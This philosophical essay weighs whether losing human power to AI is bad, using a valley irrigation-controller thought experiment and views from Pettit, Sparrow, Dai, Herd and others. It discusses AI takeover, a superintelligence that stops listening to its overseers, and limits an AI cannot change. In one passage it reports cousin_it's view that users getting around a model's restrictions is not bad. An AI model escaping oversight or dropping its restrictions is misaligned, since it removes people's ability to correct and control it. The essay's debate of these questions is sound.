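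Governments have found it harder to agree on rules that bind one another. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed on November 21 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The agreement shows that states with opposed interests can still act together, but slowly. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, that length will double six or seven times before the draft is due.

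## Is losing power bad if people live well?

Suppose the valley's controller does its job very well. It has paid for a clinic and a school out of the bigger harvests, everyone gets enough water, and nobody threatens anyone. The households are rich, healthy and safe, and they choose their own work, friends and religion. But the controller takes no instructions, so nothing the households could want would change how their society works. If every household came to prefer orchards, or a smaller harvest and a wilder river, the controller would open and close the gates exactly as before.

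Someone who sees nothing wrong with this has little reason to pay for keeping people in charge once AI governs better than they do.

### Power as insurance

The least controversial reason to want power is that it protects other things people want. Suppose the controller has a 1% chance each year of developing a fault that halves the harvest, from 100 sacks per household to 50. Households that can override the controller have one bad year and then fix it, while those that can't get 50 sacks every year from then on. By the fiftieth year, the fault has a 39% chance of having occurred, so the powerless households can expect only about 80 sacks that year, against 99.5 for the others. Even if meetings and maintenance for the override used up 10 sacks a year, the households that had it could expect to end up with more sacks than the others from the twenty-fourth year on.

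But if the chance of a fault were one in 100,000, the same override would take over 20,000 years to reach that point. On a purely instrumental view, power over a sufficiently reliable ruler is therefore worth almost nothing.

Human rulers have not been that reliable. Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a fairly free press. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed perhaps three million people under British rule, and independent India has had nothing on that scale. Sen argued that governments facing elections and press criticism have strong reasons to act in time. He also pointed out that ordinary undernourishment kept killing large numbers of Indians, so voting protected them better from sudden disasters than from slow neglect. A controller that wanted only the households' good would not need the threat of an election, but people would have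 to be very sure of its motives.

### Could the loss be bad in itself?

Many people would still object to a controller that never failed. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a despot who governed well, and thought the result would be one man of "superhuman mental activity" in charge of "a mentally passive people". He worried about the effect on people's character, because he thought those who never had to make decisions together would stop thinking about much beyond their private affairs. The objection is weaker in the valley, where households could still run choirs and laboratories, but people running a choir rarely have to weigh the interests of strangers.

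Arendt held that power is an end in itself, so on her view the households' loss of power could be bad even if they had not become duller. Philip Pettit, who understands domination as the ability to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices, would say that they had become less free. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) recalls the Roman view that a slave was unfree however much latitude the master allowed, and says that neo-republicans take any degree of domination to reduce freedom "in some measure". Someone could accept this and still think the clinic was worth a small loss of freedom.

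The philosopher Niko Kolodny has challenged the importance Pettit gives to freedom in this sense, and cares more about how people stand in relation to one another. In *Replies*, he says a natural remedy is to change social arrangements so that they give no one more power, authority or unmerited regard than others have. By this standard, the other households have a superior if the warden's family owns the controller. But if the controller is a mindless mechanism that nobody owns, all hundred households are equals under it, and it is hard to say whose inferiors they are.

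Pettit would also have trouble objecting to the mindless mechanism, because he holds that only an agent can dominate. Living under it would be more like living with a harsh or mild climate. Kolodny reports that a critic, Elena Icardi, thinks the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke's idea of "systemic domination" can identify an objectionable imbalance of power that Kolodny's own account misses. If the controller in the valley is not an agent, something like systemic domination seems necessary to explain what is wrong there. Without it, the main objections left are Mill's worry and the need for insurance.

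### Sparrow's argument about friendly AI

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked in 1970 that if people were lucky, intelligent machines might decide to keep them as pets. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, has said that he would like to be the family pet and have someone take care of him all the time. In 2023, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that this would be a disaster even if the machines were kind. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, lays out the argument in steps, which in simplified form are:

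1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than people and well disposed towards them, would still be able to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, and would therefore dominate them.
4. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The argument depends most on its third step. Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only when this was good for people would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. The AI might consult people first and do only what they asked, but Sparrow doubts that they could overthrow a superintelligence if it stopped listening, as citizens can overthrow a government. Sparrow also thinks that designers who tried to make the AI incapable of wanting to harm anyone would probably fail, and that a mind with such fixed desires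 might not be an agent at all. Fixing its desires would also be dangerous if the designers had misunderstood what is good for people.

He also predicts that humans might spend their lives trying to keep the AI's favor, much as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them. Even someone who doesn't share Pettit's idea of freedom would have reason to object to this. But people would behave this way only if they believed the AI's goodwill might run out, and after two centuries of kindness they might stop worrying. Pettit's theory implies that they would still be just as dominated.

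The argument also applies to weaker systems. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) argues that the algorithms behind digital advertising and social media already threaten people's freedom from unaccountable power. In those cases a company could be the master and the AI its instrument, so a law that made the company answerable might be enough.

Luck tests Sparrow's reasoning by applying it to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere in people's choices, and people could neither control this interference nor remove God from power. Anyone who accepts the argument about AI should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks people who want God to exist will have to reject one of the argument's premises, and suggests rejecting the first.

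To support this, Luck describes a future in which new technology makes humanity so decadent and fearful that it plans to destroy every alien civilisation that might become a rival. A friendly AI would prevent this if it were able to act against human interests, and so dominated humanity, but would otherwise let it happen. The AI that can intervene is clearly the better one to have. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to stop them for the right reasons. He compares this to parenting, where the philosopher Anca Gheaus has argued that children cannot get adequate care without some domination.

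The example shows that avoiding domination does not justify every sacrifice. It doesn't show that domination is harmless, and Luck agrees that people would lose some freedom. It also doesn't show how anyone could recognise a ruler who would interfere only for the right reasons, and Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be one.

### Delegation that people can take back

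A better answer to Sparrow is to accept his first two premises but deny that every powerful AI has to be a master. Pettit objects to interference that the person affected does not control. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he imagines someone who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard, on condition that the friend returns it only at twenty-four hours' notice. A friend who refuses to hand it over tonight thwarts the drinker's wish but is not a master, because the drinker set the terms.

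The valley could treat its controller in the same way. Suppose the households lend it control of the gates, and the loan ends each March unless they vote to renew it. They also keep the hand-operated gates working and use them for one week every spring. The controller could then refuse a household extra water in July, and know far more about irrigation than anyone, without dominating the valley.

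This works only under demanding conditions. The households must have reached their opinion of the controller independently, so the controller can't also run the school and the news service. They must be able to live with the consequences of ending the arrangement. A vote of the whole valley also does not give each household control. If the seventy households at the top of the canal always vote to renew because the schedule favours them, the thirty at the bottom still can't end the arrangement. They would need their own protection, such as a right to challenge the schedule before a court that the majority does not run.

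The hardest condition is that the controller must be limited by something it can't change. If it could jam the gates in March but chose not to, the households would again depend on its goodwill, which is what Sparrow objects to. Such a limit is realistic for the AI systems that run canals and hospitals today. Whether anyone could impose one on a system much more intelligent than its overseers is a technical question, and Sparrow's pessimism about it does not follow from Pettit's philosophy. Using other AI systems to guard the switch may help, but people would then need to be able to control those systems too.

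Endorsement is different when people cannot reverse it. Suppose the grandparents of today's households gave the controller permanent authority in a free and well-informed vote. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people cannot use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up the freedom that justified letting them choose. The valley's case is worse in one respect, since the grandparents also gave away their grandchildren's freedom. The comfortable households at the start of this section are at best in this position, and their consent, however sincere, gives them no control.

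### Is human power always worth protecting?

The argument so far assumes that people would use their power at least tolerably well. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, thinks researchers should not take this for granted. Many of the problems they worry about in AI probably have counterparts in humans, who can also behave badly when they get new abilities or face unfamiliar situations.

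Dai made the point with David Krueger's analogy between AI and a button. Each press pays $1 million and has a 1% chance of destroying the world, so after a hundred presses the world would have a 37% chance of still existing. Krueger used the analogy to explain how competition pushes people to adopt AI they don't trust. Dai replied that if AI systems were pressing such buttons, people would call it a safety problem and try to take away the systems' power.

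Dai also doubts that people's moral instincts will keep them safe, because those instincts developed in a narrow range of circumstances. Suppose a computer game evolved creatures that seemed conscious. Would it be all right to switch the game off? Would it help to save it first, or to know that identical creatures were living on another computer? Few people have reliable intuitions about such questions, and a mistake in either direction could be terrible.

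A writer who posts as cousin_it takes nearly the opposite view, that theories are dangerous and instincts guard against them. Someone whose grand theory calls for killing a whole class of people may hold back because it feels wrong. Instinct helped in this way in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, partly because of what he later called a funny feeling in his gut. Dai came to think that instinct and reflection should check each other. This seems right, but it helps only when people have time for both.

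The strength of Dai's objection depends on whose power is at stake. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a society losing democratic control of itself. Taking the button away from everyone would make people much safer while removing little of their power. But if people also lost their say over everything else, they would lose one of their main ways of stopping anyone who still had a button. So the objection strongly supports restricting particular dangerous abilities, but gives much weaker support to putting AI in charge of civilisation. Dai himself hopes for a long pause in AI development, during which people could make enough moral and philosophical progress to deal with such problems, but he considers this unlikely.

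Some philosophers want to take many decisions away from elected politicians, for instance by giving each issue to its own legislature of citizens chosen by lot. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, argues that if one argument for such legislatures succeeded, it could also be extended to decisions that use advanced AI. People who find that unacceptable must think that something besides the quality of decisions matters, such as who makes them.

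### Might AI systems have a claim to influence?

If AI systems can be harmed or wronged, their interests count too, not only what humans stand to lose. Bales considers a society in which AI systems live alongside humans and have most of the influence because they outnumber them. This might be just if the AI systems had moral status. Humans would be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, but as a minority fairly outvoted in a much larger public.

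But Bales adds that this would not make it desirable to create such a society. Once a million new minds exist, it may be wrong to deny them a say, which is a reason to think carefully before making them. People deciding whether to have a child are in a similar position, because the child will one day have rights against them.

Moral status also doesn't automatically entitle anyone to vote. Most people think animals and small children matter morally, but no country lets them vote. AI systems raise a further difficulty because people can copy them. If the warden could add ten thousand voters to the valley's register overnight by copying one loyal adviser, a rule of one vote per mind would give the warden control of the valley. A fair rule would have to prevent this without ignoring the advisers' interests, and nobody has yet found an obviously good one.

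Dai points out that humans could also dominate others, since people who owned just a small part of the solar system could use it to create AI systems or simulated people and rule them completely. Someone who objects to domination because of what it does to those who live under it should object to this too. Sparrow's conclusion that AI's freedom and human freedom are in deep tension would then be a reason for concern about both.

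### A flourishing Earth in an AI galaxy

In most stories of AI takeover, people lose both their influence and their comfort. In Bales's galaxy case, they keep a flourishing Earth and lose only their say over everything beyond it. Bales thinks it is hard to decide whether this counts as disempowerment without first deciding how bad it is.

He mentions three relevant considerations. The first is timing, as with the society of many minds, because people who can still prevent such a future should judge it differently from people already living in it. The second is what the AI systems do with the galaxy. Humanity's lack of influence is a catastrophe if they fill it with misery, but it may hardly matter if they build something wonderful. The third is whether morality is insatiable, meaning that it demands as many resources as possible for the moral project.

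The last of these makes an enormous difference. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so if the good that people can do grows in proportion to their resources, a humanity confined to one star has lost nearly everything it could have achieved. It has lost very little if a single rich and happy planet is already about as good as things need to be. Most people would probably find both views somewhat appealing, and no fact about AI will settle which is right.

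Whether humans on Earth would be free in Pettit's sense depends on why the AI systems leave them alone. If the AI systems do so out of kindness, humans rule their own planet only as long as the kindness lasts. If human weapons deter the AI systems from attacking, humans have some control over their own safety, so they are less dominated, though perhaps more anxious. Given the choice, people might well prefer to rely on kindness, which suggests that independence is one good among several.

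### When protecting one kind of power costs another

People who agree that human power is worth protecting can still disagree about how to protect it, because measures that protect one kind of power often weaken another. Suppose a new AI tool lets any household in the valley drill a deep well. If everyone gets the tool, no warden can threaten anyone with a dry field again. But the wells all draw on the same groundwater, and to save it a hundred households must agree to stop pumping, when closing one gate would have been enough before. If only the warden gets the tool, the groundwater is easy to protect, but the households depend on the warden for water again.

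AI presents the same choice on a larger scale. According to cousin_it, the race to build AI will be fast whatever anyone does, so people should judge measures by whether they spread the resulting power or concentrate it. He accepts some unusual implications, such as that it isn't bad for users to get around a model's restrictions or for someone to copy a company's model without permission. He hopes that if everybody becomes more capable, people will act together more, and democracy and human rights will become easier to sustain.

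Dai does not see how a wide distribution of power could last. Power is already very unevenly distributed, and superintelligence seems likely to make it more so. Spreading power also does not make the people who receive it wiser. Dai would rather work on the reasons power corrupts, but that depends on a pause that may never happen, so it is not obviously more practical.

In a separate debate with cousin_it, Seth Herd, another writer on AI safety, argued that it would be safer for one person to control a superintelligent AI than for many people to have AI that could seize power or invent new weapons. Herd reasoned that if enough people had such AI, someone would eventually use it for one of these purposes. To prevent this, defenders would have to either counter every kind of attack or watch everyone, and watching everyone would concentrate power anyway.

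In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd makes the more surprising claim that absolute power would improve most people who held it. He argues that past rulers were always in danger from rivals, and that a ruler with nothing to fear could be generous. He acknowledges that he has to predict this from psychology, since nobody has ever been that secure. He puts the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1% to 10%, which would be a very large risk to take with everyone's future.

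Against this, cousin_it points to King Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese atrociously at the same time. Since both groups had the same king, his character alone can't explain the difference. The difference fits the view that people fare worse the less they can do about their ruler. Herd could answer that Leopold wanted the Congo's rubber and ivory, while someone with a superintelligent AI would need nothing from anyone. But cousin_it thinks a ruler who needs nothing from people has little reason to keep them around. He is less convincing when he expects governments' more powerful AI to stop any weapon individuals can build, since one weapon without a good defence would prove him wrong.

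The numbers matter here, as a small invented model shows. Suppose that 1% of people would use great power to benefit everyone, that one in 10,000 would use it to destroy everything, and that a single person of either kind is enough to have that effect, with the destroyers prevailing if both are present. The chance of a good outcome then depends on how many randomly chosen people hold power:

| People who hold power | Chance of at least one benefactor and no destroyer |
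|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 37% |

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses a more developed model and likewise finds that if some people might be destroyers, adding powerholders helps only up to a point. It concludes that preventing coups by small groups matters more than preventing looser forms of concentration, such as growing inequality of wealth. The main weakness of both models is that they treat powerholders as if they were picked at random. Ten people who seized power together would probably be friends or colleagues with similar values, and so provide less variety than ten strangers.

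The models also assume that each powerholder acts alone. In practice, using power can require other people's agreement, as when two officers must both turn a key to launch a missile. This stops one person from causing destruction alone, but it also lets one stubborn person block something good. Herd and cousin_it both say they would prefer not to build superintelligence at all, or to build one that acts morally instead of obeying a particular person. Herd came to think they had mostly been making two compatible points, that nobody should give an elite control over such AI and that nobody should give everyone an AI capable of taking over the world. He would keep access broad until AI becomes an existential threat, and he expects whoever is leading the race by then, probably the American president, to judge when it has become one.
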